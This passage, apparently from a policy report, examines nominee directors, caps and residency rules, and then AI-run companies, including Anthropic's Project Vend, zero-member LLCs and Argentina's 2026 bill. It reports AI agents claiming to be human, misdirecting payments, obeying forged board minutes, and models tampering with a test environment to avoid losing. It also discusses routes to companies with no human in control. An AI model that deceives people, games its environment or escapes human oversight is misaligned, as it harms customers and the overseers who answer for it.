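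Pattern searches threaten professional nominees, who make their money by using the same name many times. Jofre and Knobel suggest that people linked to more than 20 companies are likely to be senior managers or nominees. At the €400 a year per company that the Mauritius agency charged, a nominee who stopped at 20 to avoid attention would earn €8,000 a year, even if the agency kept nothing. Clients would then have to pay more or turn to a relative, whom such a search would miss.

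## Which rules have made a legally required person do the job?

A search of the company register can identify a man who directs 300 companies. Directing that many is legal in Britain, but may well be illegal in Ireland or India. Other countries require a director to live locally or hold a licence, and Singapore now makes nominees declare themselves. All these rules apply to the registered director, while other laws deal with the hidden owner. Some have made registered directors easier to find and punish, but there is little evidence that they have made those directors take part in running companies. Rules for senior bankers, and for executives who certify company accounts, seem to have done better.

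### Caps on directorships

In the 1990s many companies were registered in Ireland but did no business there and were not resident there for tax. The government responded with measures that included a limit of 25 directorships per person. Ireland's parliament heard in February 1999 that the limit was meant to curb the use of nominee directors "as a means of disguising beneficial ownership or control" (Oireachtas, 1999). The same package required each new company to show that it intended to carry on some activity in Ireland, and either to appoint an Irish-resident director or to provide a bond of £20,000. A tax law treated nearly every company registered in Ireland as resident there.

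Irish shells then disappeared in large numbers. The tax authority wrote to about 80,000 companies that had never registered for tax, and by May 2001 about 35,000 of them had come off the register. But the cap probably explains little of this drop. The minister called the tax rule the "key change" in the Oireachtas' *Written Answers* (2001), and a shell that was Irish only for tax reasons would have left however many posts its director held.

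The cap also has large gaps. It excludes public companies, some financial companies and any company officially certified as having a real link to the Irish economy (Oireachtas, 2024). A holding company and its subsidiary count as one. In 2013 The Irish Times' *Ireland's top 10 directors* found two employees of a Dublin formation agent on the boards of 409 and 399 live companies. Their manager said that they "act as director for one day only" to speed up company formation, and that the register takes weeks to update. If so, each employee held far fewer directorships at any one time, but hundreds of companies still started with a director who had no part in running them.

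Exemptions cover most financial vehicles as well, according to The Irish Times' *The companies they keep*. The International Monetary Fund later found lawyers and bankers in Dublin who sat on "tens and in some cases hundreds" of boards of special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold particular assets. The Irish Times' *IMF queries lawyers and bankers on hundreds of IFSC boards* put the sector's assets at more than €700 billion. Ireland's central bank had no power to oversee how these boards worked.

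For years Irish officials could not reliably count how many directorships each person held, because some directors registered under different versions of their names or with different addresses. Directors have had to give their personal public service number, which identifies them for tax and welfare, only since June 2023, 24 years after the cap became law. Registry figures obtained for Business Post's *Over 150 people hold directorships at 25 companies raising governance concerns* showed 151 people with more than 25 directorships, though some of them may hold exempt posts. The Corporate Enforcement Authority would not say whether it had ever investigated a breach, according to Business Post's *Corporate Enforcement Authority refuses to disclose investigations into overboarding*.

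The Irish sanction is severe on paper because any appointment beyond the limit is void. But voiding an appointment could leave a company with no director, which would hurt its creditors and employees more than the nominee, so officials may be reluctant to enforce the rule.

India lets a person be a director of at most 20 companies, no more than ten of them public. Each director has an official identification number, which makes it easier to detect people who exceed the limit. In 2015 a government investigation team found 2,627 people above the limit, who were directors of 77,696 companies between them, according to Business Today's *SIT on Black money* (2015). That is about 30 each, or more if some of them sat on the same boards.

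India has since made it cheaper to break the cap on directorships. Under the original 2013 law, the minimum fine was 5,000 rupees a day. A lower tribunal let one director settle for 50,000 rupees after 272 days over the limit. In *The Registrar of Companies, West Bengal Versus Karan Kishore Samtani* (2020), the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal raised this to 1.36 million (272 × 5,000), saying it had no power to go below the minimum. But Parliament had by then changed the penalty to 2,000 rupees a day with a ceiling of 200,000, which a director reaches after 100 days. Jasbir Singh, whose case TaxGuru reproduces, reported himself to the registrar after 1,258 days over the limit. At the daily rate he would have owed 2,516,000 rupees, but because of the ceiling he paid 200,000. At the old minimum rate he would have owed about 6.3 million.

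A cap on directorships at least makes the job possible. Under a cap of 20, Sarah Petre-Mears's 1,200 companies would need 60 directors. In a 2,000-hour working year, each director could spend 100 hours on each company, compared with her 100 minutes. But the cap does not make directors use those hours, and a client can get round it by hiring more people. In 2022 Indian investigators found a firm paying dummy directors to sit on the boards of several shell companies each (Business Today, *Massive crackdown on Chinese shell companies in India*, 2022).

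In 2019 an Indian member of parliament asked whether drivers and domestic helps had been found among company directors. The ministry replied that its database did not record directors' jobs. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Weeding out ghost directors* (2019), the ministry had deactivated 1.94 million director numbers whose holders had not filed identity details, and registrars had disqualified 424,454 directors in two years because their companies had stopped filing accounts or returns. Both figures are far larger than any the cap has produced, and both came from checking whether people had filed the required papers.

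### New Zealand's resident director

SP Trading, the company that leased the plane stopped in Bangkok in 2009 with North Korean weapons on board, was registered in Auckland, and its sole director, Lu Zhang, lived in New Zealand. She had signed a power of attorney that gave two Ukrainians all authority over the company, and another New Zealand company held the shares on trust for them, according to the Office of the Minister for Economic Development's *New Zealand Company Registration Process*. These were the standard nominee papers, and the company's public record looked entirely local.

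Between January 2006 and February 2010, New Zealand's police and customs service received 134 enquiries about 143 New Zealand companies implicated in smuggling, money laundering and tax fraud abroad. In many of the cases investigators saw, a local agent had sold a package of company documents to an overseas broker, and the company's sole director and sole shareholder both lived abroad.

The New Zealand government proposed requiring every company to have a director living in the country. The Ministry of Economic Development's *Company Registration Processes* (2010) lists a limitation of this rule, which is that companies might appoint a nominee "with no real role in the business", as SP Trading had done. The rule would therefore not have stopped SP Trading, but it would have given officials someone in the country whom they could question, serve with papers and prosecute. Zhang, SP Trading's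 nominee, was within reach, for example, and prosecutors charged her with 75 offences of making false statements in company registration forms, the NZ Herald reported.

Officials also considered requiring a local agent, who would accept legal papers, keep the company's records and file its returns, but have no say in running it. Every public agency consulted had reservations, because the agent would be accountable for almost nothing. That is a fair objection if the aim is deterrence. But an agent who only had to keep records and hand them over could do the job for the NZ$500 to NZ$2,000 a year that the ministry estimated. The ministry thought a resident director of a small company might cost only a few hundred dollars, which is too little to pay for much of the management that the law includes in a director's job.

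New Zealand's resident-director rule applied to new companies from 1 May 2015, and existing ones had until 28 October to comply. A director living in Australia also qualifies if they direct an Australian company, because the two countries enforce each other's low-level fines (Mondaq, *New residency and information requirements for directors*). The business ministry, MBIE, had expected the rule to affect about 4,200 of 550,000 companies and classed around 1,200 of those as high risk (*Misuse of NZ companies and limited partnerships*). In December 2015 the registrar removed 2,433 companies that had no qualifying director (New Zealand Law Society, *Registrar of Companies looks at Companies Register changes*).

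That is more than half the number the ministry had expected to affect, and the clearest result of any of these company-law rules. Many owners were apparently unwilling to pay even a few hundred dollars a year, or to go to the trouble of finding a willing resident. Some of the companies were probably dormant already, and a criminal who lost one could have bought another elsewhere.

Company formation firms responded to New Zealand's residence rule by selling the services of resident directors. Tetra Consultants' *Nominee director service in New Zealand* advertises a package for foreign clients that includes a nominee director, a local secretary and a registered office. interest.co.nz described Australian nominees as a "backdoor entry" to the register. In Singapore, whose residence rule New Zealand cited as a model, local accountants had already served as nominee directors. Australian officials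 told the ministry that they saw little misuse of Australian companies by foreigners and credited their own residence rule, but the ministry called this evidence anecdotal.

### Licences and declarations

Since 2014 the Cayman Islands has required anyone who directs 20 or more regulated funds or similar businesses to hold a professional director's licence from its Monetary Authority. People with fewer posts need only register. The Authority can refuse an unsuitable applicant or withdraw a licence, and a full-time director whose licence is withdrawn loses their livelihood. But the law does not cover directors of ordinary Cayman companies, and it does not limit how many posts a director can hold. Professional directors must also carry liability insurance, which helps investors who win a claim but means that the insurer bears much of the cost of a director's carelessness.

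Singapore's two Acts of 2024 gave more responsibility to the agents who supply nominee directors. Since 9 June 2025, every business that provides corporate services has had to register with the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), Singapore's company registrar, according to ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024*. Nobody may act as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered provider has arranged the appointment and assessed the person as fit and proper (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Corporate service providers to carry out fit and proper assessment*). During the debate on the bill, the minister, Indranee Rajah, said that some agents had used people who were "clearly unfit" to be directors. An individual who breaks the rule on nominee directors can be fined up to S$10,000, according to Sovereign Group's *Singapore approves changes to regime for CSPs and nominee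 directors and shareholders*.

These checks would probably have caught Er Beng Hwa, the unemployed man who signed for 186 companies. They would have been less useful against Zheng Jia, the accountant who hired him, because Zheng had the qualifications and, as the agent, would have decided whether Er was fit. The maximum fine of S$10,000 is also no more than Zheng charged seven to ten of his 384 companies for a year, although a court can still send a nominee to prison for neglecting a director's duties.

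The second Act, in force since 16 June 2025, seems more promising. It requires companies to tell ACRA which of their directors and shareholders are nominees and who nominated them (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024*). Singapore has in effect accepted that the required local director may be a nominee. Honest clients lose little by the disclosure, but dishonest ones can still name a false nominator, so the declaration is only as reliable as the agent's checks. Both Acts have been in force only since June 2025, too short a time to show whether agents have become more selective or the business has moved to relatives and employees who don't sign "by way of business".

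British nominees now have to pass the identity check, but the long-postponed restriction on corporate directors still had no start date in August 2026, according to *UK Ban on Overseas Corporate Directors*, a guide by the accountancy firm Lanop. The restriction would bar overseas companies from being directors and let a British company serve only if all its own directors were people with verified identities. Chains of corporate directors would become shorter and easier to follow, but the person at the end could still sign papers without reading them.

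### Are nominee directors a fair sample?

Nominee directors are a badly biased sample of legally required people, because they became known through leaks, scandals and prosecutions, and journalists don't write about required people who do the work. The rule that a company must have a human director is also no burden for most companies, because the person who runs the business, such as the owner of a bakery, is also its director. As a rough guide to the proportions, New Zealand's ministry estimated that fewer than one company in 100 lacked a director living in New Zealand or Australia. The rest already met the residency rule.

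People in control appoint nominees when the law requires a person they do not otherwise need. That person only has to satisfy the law, and the cheapest candidate is one who will do nothing else. Some other laws avoid this by placing a duty on someone who is already in charge.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is one such rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped punishment by claiming not to know what their subordinates were doing, or by pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that activity and asks whether that manager took the steps reasonably expected of someone in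 that position. Parliament originally meant to make managers prove that they had, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect.

Under the regime, managers can be fined for relying on others without proper checks. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts afterwards. A sister company had built the system and assured the bank that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank tested those assurances properly. The Weavering directors had also trusted someone else's report, but in the end they paid nothing.

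The regime has produced few such cases. The first came in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job. Enforcement on this scale cannot frighten many people by itself. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation, published in December 2020, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but few were likely to tell their regulator otherwise. The statements of responsibility may be better evidence, because a manager who has signed one has a reason to ask what is happening in that area before something goes wrong. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by cutting back the approvals and the yearly certification of less senior staff, but they kept the principle that a named manager answers for each area.

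### Signing the accounts

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American chief executives and chief financial officers have had to certify their companies' quarterly and annual reports. The Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress that he knew of no attempt to hide the company's debts. Both executives must state that they have reviewed each report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have assessed the controls meant to bring problems to their attention. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring ten years in prison, or 20 if the signer acts wilfully.

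An executive's signature certifying the company's figures looks like what a nominee sells, but the executive can order people to find things out. Many companies responded to the requirement by having divisional managers sign similar statements to the executives above them. That may be partly a way of spreading blame, but it also means that people who know whether the figures are right are asked to confirm them.

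The criminal penalty has had mixed results. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors have to prove what the signer knew, and the same difficulty allowed the Weavering directors to escape liability.

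Another part of the Act avoids this problem. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives must repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although regulators had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A federal appeals court had held in 2010, in *Cohen v. Viray*, that a company may not agree to cover such a repayment. British rules similarly forbid financial firms to pay or insure against their managers' regulatory fines. A nominee director's indemnity is meant to provide this kind of cover.

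### Doctors who own clinics on paper

American medicine has a required person who looks much more like the nominee director. Many states allow only doctors to own a medical practice, on the theory that a doctor will put patients before profit. Investors who want to buy clinics get round this by having a friendly doctor own the practice while they own a separate management company, which hires the office staff, handles the billing and takes a large part of the income as its fee. The doctor also signs an agreement that lets the management company transfer the doctor's shares to another doctor of its choice, often for a token sum. Much like the undated resignation letter, this agreement lets the company replace an owner who objects.

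The states required ownership as a stand-in for control, but the contracts have separated the two, so the ownership requirement has become nominal. The doctors who treat patients in these clinics may still be doing excellent work.

Oregon tried to reunite ownership and control of medical practices in June 2025 with Senate Bill 951. The law bars a management company and its staff from owning or controlling a majority of a practice they manage, and restricts the agreements used to replace an owner. It also bars the company from controlling certain decisions, including hiring and firing clinicians and setting prices. Oregon had for years required doctors to hold a majority of the shares, and by passing the new law it acknowledged that this had not been enough. Clinics that already existed have until January 2029 to comply with the main restrictions.

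### What the working examples share

| Required person | Defined task | Posts per person | Power over the work | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director in Ireland or India | General duties | 25 or 20, with exemptions | Often none, if a nominee | Void appointment, or a small fine |
| Resident director in New Zealand | General duties | No limit | Often none, if a nominee | Prosecution, within reach |
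| British senior manager | Written statement of areas | Usually one firm or group | Runs those areas | Fine that nobody else may pay |
| American certifying executive | Review accounts and controls | Usually one company | Runs the company or its finances | Repaid bonuses, prison |
| Doctor who owns a clinic for investors | Hold the shares | Often several clinics | Little | Discipline by the medical board |

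In the two rows where the required person did real work, the role combines a task that someone can check, few posts per person, authority over staff or money, and a penalty that falls on the individual. Because both cases have all four features, they do not show how much each one matters, but the other examples suggest that no single feature is sufficient. India limited the number of posts per person and got more dummy directors. In Singapore, Zheng sought clients despite the threat of prison. Before 2016, British bankers had ample authority, yet they told Parliament that they had not known what was happening.

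Of the four, power is probably the hardest for a law to create. A regulator can write a job description or ban an indemnity, but it cannot easily make a company obey someone it hired for a signature. The British and American rules avoided this problem by choosing people who were already in charge, but an AI-run company may not have such people. Senior bankers and chief executives also differ from Er Beng Hwa in income, training and reputation, any of which might explain why they take more care. Oregon may provide a cleaner test from 2029, when the doctors who own existing clinics on paper will remain but the management companies will have lost much of their power to replace them.

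## Can an AI run a company, and which humans must it have?

If nobody is in charge of an AI-run company, a legislator has to decide who should be and what that person must do. Businesses have let AI agents run shops, but always inside ordinary companies with human directors. Some American scholars argue that a company could lawfully have no humans at all, and in 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill that it presented as allowing almost that.

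### Shops run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic let a copy of its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, set up the experiment, called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on the office messaging system, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop.

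Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. For about a day it also wrote as if it were human, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

The shop mostly made money in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, with newer models and another agent acting as chief executive. The agents were still weak on law. They supported a plan to agree a price for a large delivery of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

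The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a similar machine that year and lost hundreds of dollars. Its reporters gave the agents forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the AI chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents accepted the minutes and made the goods free. A human manager can also fall for a forgery, but would probably know who was on the board.

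Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine. Legally it owned nothing and could not hire anyone or owe a supplier money, because no legal system yet treats an AI model as a person. If someone had taken the guard's job, their claim for unpaid wages would have been against a company with human directors. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna chose the stock and recruited human staff. Andon Labs took the lease and legally employed them.

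In these shops the AI system made most of the day-to-day decisions, and a company was responsible for them. The company's people were not nominees, because they could read the agent's messages, change its instructions or switch it off. They also had good reason to watch, because they were running an experiment. An owner with 500 such shops would have less time for each, and might not want to hear about a problem until a shop stopped making money.

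Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people for physical errands through a website called RentAHuman. Running errands is far from serving as a director, but an AI agent with an email account and a means of payment could approach ordinary company formation agents to find a director. Some formation agents require no identity documents, so they cannot tell whether a customer is human. Rules requiring nominees to disclose who is behind them would be a bigger obstacle. A nominee director in Singapore must declare who nominated them, and one hired by an AI agent acting alone would have nobody to name.

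### A company with no members

American states require a corporation's directors to be human, but not the managers of a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and a longer article the next year, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that these two features would let software control a company with no human involved.

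Suppose Carla forms an LLC, becomes its only member and gives it $10,000. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain trading program decides, and then she resigns. If the company survives, it still owns the $10,000 and can make contracts and go to court, and no one has the power to change the agreement. The program then controls a company that has legal rights, although it has none of its own.

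The company might not survive losing its last member. Delaware dissolves an LLC with no members left unless someone steps in, normally within 90 days. A model act that many other states have adopted in some form also allows 90 days without members. Bayern argued that Carla could write this limit out of her operating agreement, because it is not on the model act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes assume a company has members, and that courts would not treat a gap in the drafting as permission to do without them.

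Scherer is probably right about what a judge would do, but someone would first have to bring a case. Delaware's public record does not list an LLC's members, so no official would notice that Carla had left. Her former company could keep trading until a creditor or a bank asked who was in charge. She could also form two LLCs that own each other, the ring arrangement that can leave an ownership chain with no human at the end. Each would always have a member, so the 90 days would never start.

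Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) LoPucki argued that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison is the greatest advantage. Legal personhood would give the software an identity to trade under, and other people would not know they were dealing with a program. LoPucki also thought governments would find it very hard to stop this, because most do not know who controls the companies they register and companies can easily move.

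States also compete for companies. Delaware collects more than a billion dollars a year from them in taxes and fees. The law of the state where a company registers generally governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. So if California banned memberless companies, founders could register in a state that allowed them. LoPucki expected this competition to defeat any single government's attempt to control such companies.

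The prediction about crime is still a conjecture. The best-known AI-run businesses so far have been lawful, and at first they struggled to make a profit. There is clearer evidence of competition between states. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), bodies whose rules run partly as software on a shared digital ledger. It let an LLC register as "algorithmically managed", provided that people could still update the software. The company also needed a registered agent in Wyoming, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. New Zealand's officials considered accepting an agent with this limited role in place of a resident director, but rejected the idea.

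The law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted in June 2026 that English law does not recognise AI as a legal person and that Parliament was not considering any proposal to change this. British companies still need a human director.

### Four ways to use an AI

Bayern and LoPucki dealt with the extreme case. Knobel distinguishes four ways someone might use AI to set up or control a company, only two of which create problems for the rules on beneficial owners.

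In the first, a human controls the company and uses AI to forge the identity of a person supposedly behind it. Knobel regards this as little different from hiring a nominee, though it may be worse for investigators, who can question a hired nominee but not an invented one. In the second, a human remains in control while AI registers companies in bulk, choosing their names and countries. These resemble the ready-made companies that formation agents keep for sale, and Knobel would apply the same rules to both.

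The third case is a company that a person registers and then leaves entirely to an AI system. Knobel argues that the owner still controls the company if the software only carries out the owner's instructions, such as buying gold below one price and selling it above another. But some systems act with substantial autonomy, in ways that even their developers cannot always predict. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for such a system has no real influence over the company's decisions and could not reasonably count as its owner on the basis of control.

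That goes too far for most companies an AI system could run today. A founder who cannot predict what an agent will buy can usually still cancel its subscription, empty its account or give it new instructions. Andon Labs could not predict what Claudius would do, but it still controlled the shop. Knobel's description fits a founder who has given up those powers, as Carla did. Knobel accepts that the law could still treat someone as an owner because of their shares, however little control they have.

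In the fourth case, a person asks a freely available AI model to make money, and the model decides on its own to set up and run companies. The person may own no shares and may not know the companies exist. Knobel suggests looking for whoever receives the money. A registry could also try to keep AI systems from registering companies, for example with the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human, but Knobel thinks AI may eventually solve those too. An identity check like Britain's is a stronger barrier, because the AI would have to find a real person willing to lend their name or forge an identity well enough to pass.

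### What Argentina's bill requires

El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentina's 1972 company law does not provide for a company without persons behind it, either human beings or legal persons that humans represent. At the end of May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the law. Milei called the new kind of company a "non-human corporation", and Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required".

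Press accounts disagreed about whether the bill required a responsible human. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that the most autonomous kind of company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the original bill did not require a responsible human. The bill's text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), dated 28 May, partly supports both accounts because it creates two different things.

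The first is the "automated company". Under Article 14, a company of any type is automated if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. Its founding document must declare this, and its name must include the word *Automatizada*, which would at least warn customers. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. Article 14 does not mention a responsible human, so iProfesional's reading is understandable.

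But the general company rules otherwise still apply to an automated company. Article 88 gives the management of every company to one or more "administrators", the bill's general term for directors, who may be human or legal persons. If the administrator is a legal person, Article 92 requires it to name one human to carry out the role permanently. Article 102 allows administrators to use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must still configure the system and supervise it and its results. An ordinary automated company would therefore have a human acting as administrator, with a legal duty to supervise the AI.

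This duty could be weaker in the simplified joint-stock company, the bill's most flexible type of company. Its members may agree to depart from many of the general rules, and Article 256 lets them limit or waive "certain duties", which the bill does not list, that administrators owe to the company. Article 2 adds that, in case of doubt, a rule is a default that the members can change. A founder's lawyer would probably argue that members can therefore limit or waive the duty to supervise the AI, although a court might disagree. The Weavering directors escaped paying $111 million because of a clause in their fund's constitution, so it matters whether members can waive this duty.

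The second new form is the DAO, which the bill makes a separate type of company. Article 260 settles the dispute over this type in Stanciuc's favour, since it requires one or more human beings as legal representatives. They bind the organisation in every act that requires a human, and the public register records their names.

The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and takes charge of setting up the organisation. Article 260 specifies human persons, but Article 261 has only the word "person", so a company could apparently be the promoter. The promoter has unlimited liability for debts incurred before registration, but only until the organisation is registered and takes them over. Creditors owed $3,000 in legal and technical fees from the setup could claim the whole sum from the promoter before registration, but not afterwards. If the software loses $3 million of customers'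 money a month after registration, this rule does not make the promoter pay any of it.

Milei's remark about shareholders is accurate only in a limited sense. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, and Article 24 allows companies to be members of other companies. A company could therefore have no human direct shareholders, as is already true of many subsidiaries. The bill does not make an AI system a person, so an AI agent could not hold the shares itself.

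### Whose liability?

The human who represents a DAO would face less liability than an ordinary administrator. An administrator is liable for harm caused by carelessness, but under Article 257 a representative is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the founding document or the instructions of the competent body. A representative who signs a ruinous loan without reading it, because the organisation's procedures called for a signature, might therefore not be liable to anyone.

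A representative who refuses to sign could be worse off, since ignoring instructions is one of the grounds for liability. The nominee director in the Vanuatu agency's contract promised to act only on the owner's instructions, and the bill would make something close to that promise a legal duty for a DAO's representative. The instructions may come from votes by human members or from the software's own rules, and the bill does not specify what a representative should do if the software's instructions are foolish but lawful.

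Other provisions would make DAOs easier to investigate than many existing companies. Only people whose identity has been checked may acquire a stake, and the software must always link every stake to its holder. An organisation that removes this link is dissolved. If anti-money-laundering law requires the organisation to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, one of its human representatives must serve as compliance officer. However, officials would need a court order to examine any part of the software protected by trade secrecy or intellectual property law, so they might have excellent records of who owns an organisation without being able to see the reasons for its decisions.

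The bill also bans hidden partners and "name-lenders" and makes them liable without limit, though only after the company's own assets run out. This is much harsher than the English approach to nominee shareholders. The ban appears among the rules on partners, so it probably does not cover a person hired as an administrator or representative.

### The argument in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented the bill to senators on 24 June and told them there was "no reason to think" that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Diario Panorama's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) summarises his case as modernising company law so that businesses could operate without employees. Supporters also argue that Argentina could attract investment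 in the digital economy, as in Diario Panorama's opinion article *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026), published three days after the presentation.

Sturzenegger's claim about safety is hard to test because there are hardly any AI-run companies to compare. The shop experiments suggest that agents can become better at business within months, and that they can agree to something illegal without noticing. Neither finding shows whether an AI-run company would harm people more often than one run by humans, who are also fallible and sometimes dishonest.

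The bill stalled for some weeks, and the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). Twelve experts spoke at that day's hearing. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* records that Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, agreed that the 1972 act needed replacing but called the bill a charter for dishonesty. He thought its only use was to limit business owners' liability so that they answered for nothing. The automated company was among the most contested parts of the bill, according to Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026).

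Matías Álvarez, the head of the financial intelligence unit, replied that the bill kept and strengthened the anti-money-laundering system. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, told the senators that founders were leaving Argentina because Delaware's laws suited them better. This is the competition that LoPucki described, but Heredia Querro saw it as a reason to pass the bill.

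The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a broader objection in the Financial Times, summarised by Trowers & Hamlins, that a human chief executive fears both bankruptcy and prison, while an AI can at most be made to avoid bankruptcy. He also cited tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which advanced models that were about to lose a contest tampered with its environment to change the result. Harari worried that an AI system close to insolvency would treat legal rules, which are a company's environment, in the same way.

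Harari was responding to Milei's description more than to the text of the bill. Under Articles 88 and 102, an automated company would have an administrator whom a victim could sue. But a civil suit could not send the administrator to prison, and a court could convict the administrator of a crime only for the administrator's own conduct. If the AI system does something that would be fraud if a human did it, and the administrator was merely careless, there may be nobody with the guilty intention that most serious crimes require.

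On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced a change meant to make responsibility for automated companies firmer, with "physical" persons (human beings, in Argentine legal usage) answerable. But she also said that the management should include at least one legal person competent enough to control automated systems. iProfesional and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) both reported that the responsible party could be a natural or a legal person.

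So a company could fill the post that was supposed to guarantee human responsibility. If Article 92 stayed in the bill, the appointed company would have to name a human to do the work, but it could replace that human at any time without giving the automated company a reason. An owner who holds a nominee's undated resignation letter can likewise remove the nominee at any time. But the appointed company and the person who represents it would be jointly liable for what the named human did, and a firm with assets is more likely to be able to pay a large claim than a clerk is.

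The competence requirement is new and is the most useful part of the announcement. Section 155 of Britain's Companies Act requires only that a company have at least one human director. Bullrich's version would require the person to be able to control the system, though she did not explain who would test this. The wording was still under discussion when she spoke.

iProfesional expected no vote by the full Senate before the second week of September. Late that month Milei was in New York, promising limited liability for AI companies at the United Nations and to business audiences, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). It is unclear how far the bill has moved since then. A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*,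 also covers automated companies and DAOs, and has human responsibility in its title. The senate of Corrientes province has meanwhile objected that parts of the government's bill, including its rules for company registries, may intrude on provincial powers (Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*).

### Deciding, knowing and answering

The table compares the roles on the three jobs that company law gives a human director.

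| Required role | Who can fill it | Deciding | Knowing | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British director | At least one must be human | Must exercise independent judgement | Must take reasonable care | Damages, disqualification, prison for crimes |
| Wyoming registered agent | A person or a firm | No role | No duty | Accepts legal papers |
| Argentine administrator of an automated company | A human, or a legal person that names one | May leave decisions to AI | Must configure and supervise the system | Damages for carelessness or intent |
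| Argentine representative of a DAO | A human | Acts that require a human | No specific duty to supervise | Damages, but not for carelessness alone |
| Argentine promoter of a DAO | Apparently any person | Sets up the organisation | No continuing duty | Formation debts, until registration |
| Bullrich's responsible party | A human or a legal person | Control over the system | Must be competent | Wording not settled |

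The administrator of an automated company has the most substantial of the human roles in the Argentine bill. Under the bill, an AI system makes the decisions and the administrator configures and supervises it. This is more realistic than the job British law gives a director who sits above an AI system, because section 173 still requires the director's own judgement on matters the system may settle in seconds. It is also harder to fake in court, since a prosecutor or creditor could ask for evidence of the supervision. But the bill sets no minimum level of supervision, so an administrator who glanced at a monthly summary could claim to have supervised, and a judge would have to decide whether that was enough.

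The representative of a DAO would have a much smaller role, although this is the only post explicitly reserved for a human. Stanciuc is therefore right that Argentina "still can't do without humans", but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the law would guarantee that a registered person existed and could sign, but would require that person to understand very little.

None of the Argentine roles has a limit on how many companies one person can serve. A specialist firm might use that freedom well by building tools to monitor hundreds of automated companies and employing engineers who understood them. Another could employ one person to sign for all of its companies, as Mossack Fonseca did. Bullrich's test of competence would distinguish between the two firms only if somebody looked at the work as well as the qualifications.

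## What must people who oversee AI do, and what do they do in practice?

The Argentine bill would make an administrator supervise an automated company's AI system without setting a minimum level of supervision. European rules are more detailed. Between them, legislators and regulators expect an overseer to understand the system, have the authority to overrule it and have enough time to check what it proposes. In experiments and company records, many people in this position have approved nearly everything the software proposed. Some groups have done much better, usually because they had information the software lacked.

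### The overseer in the AI Act

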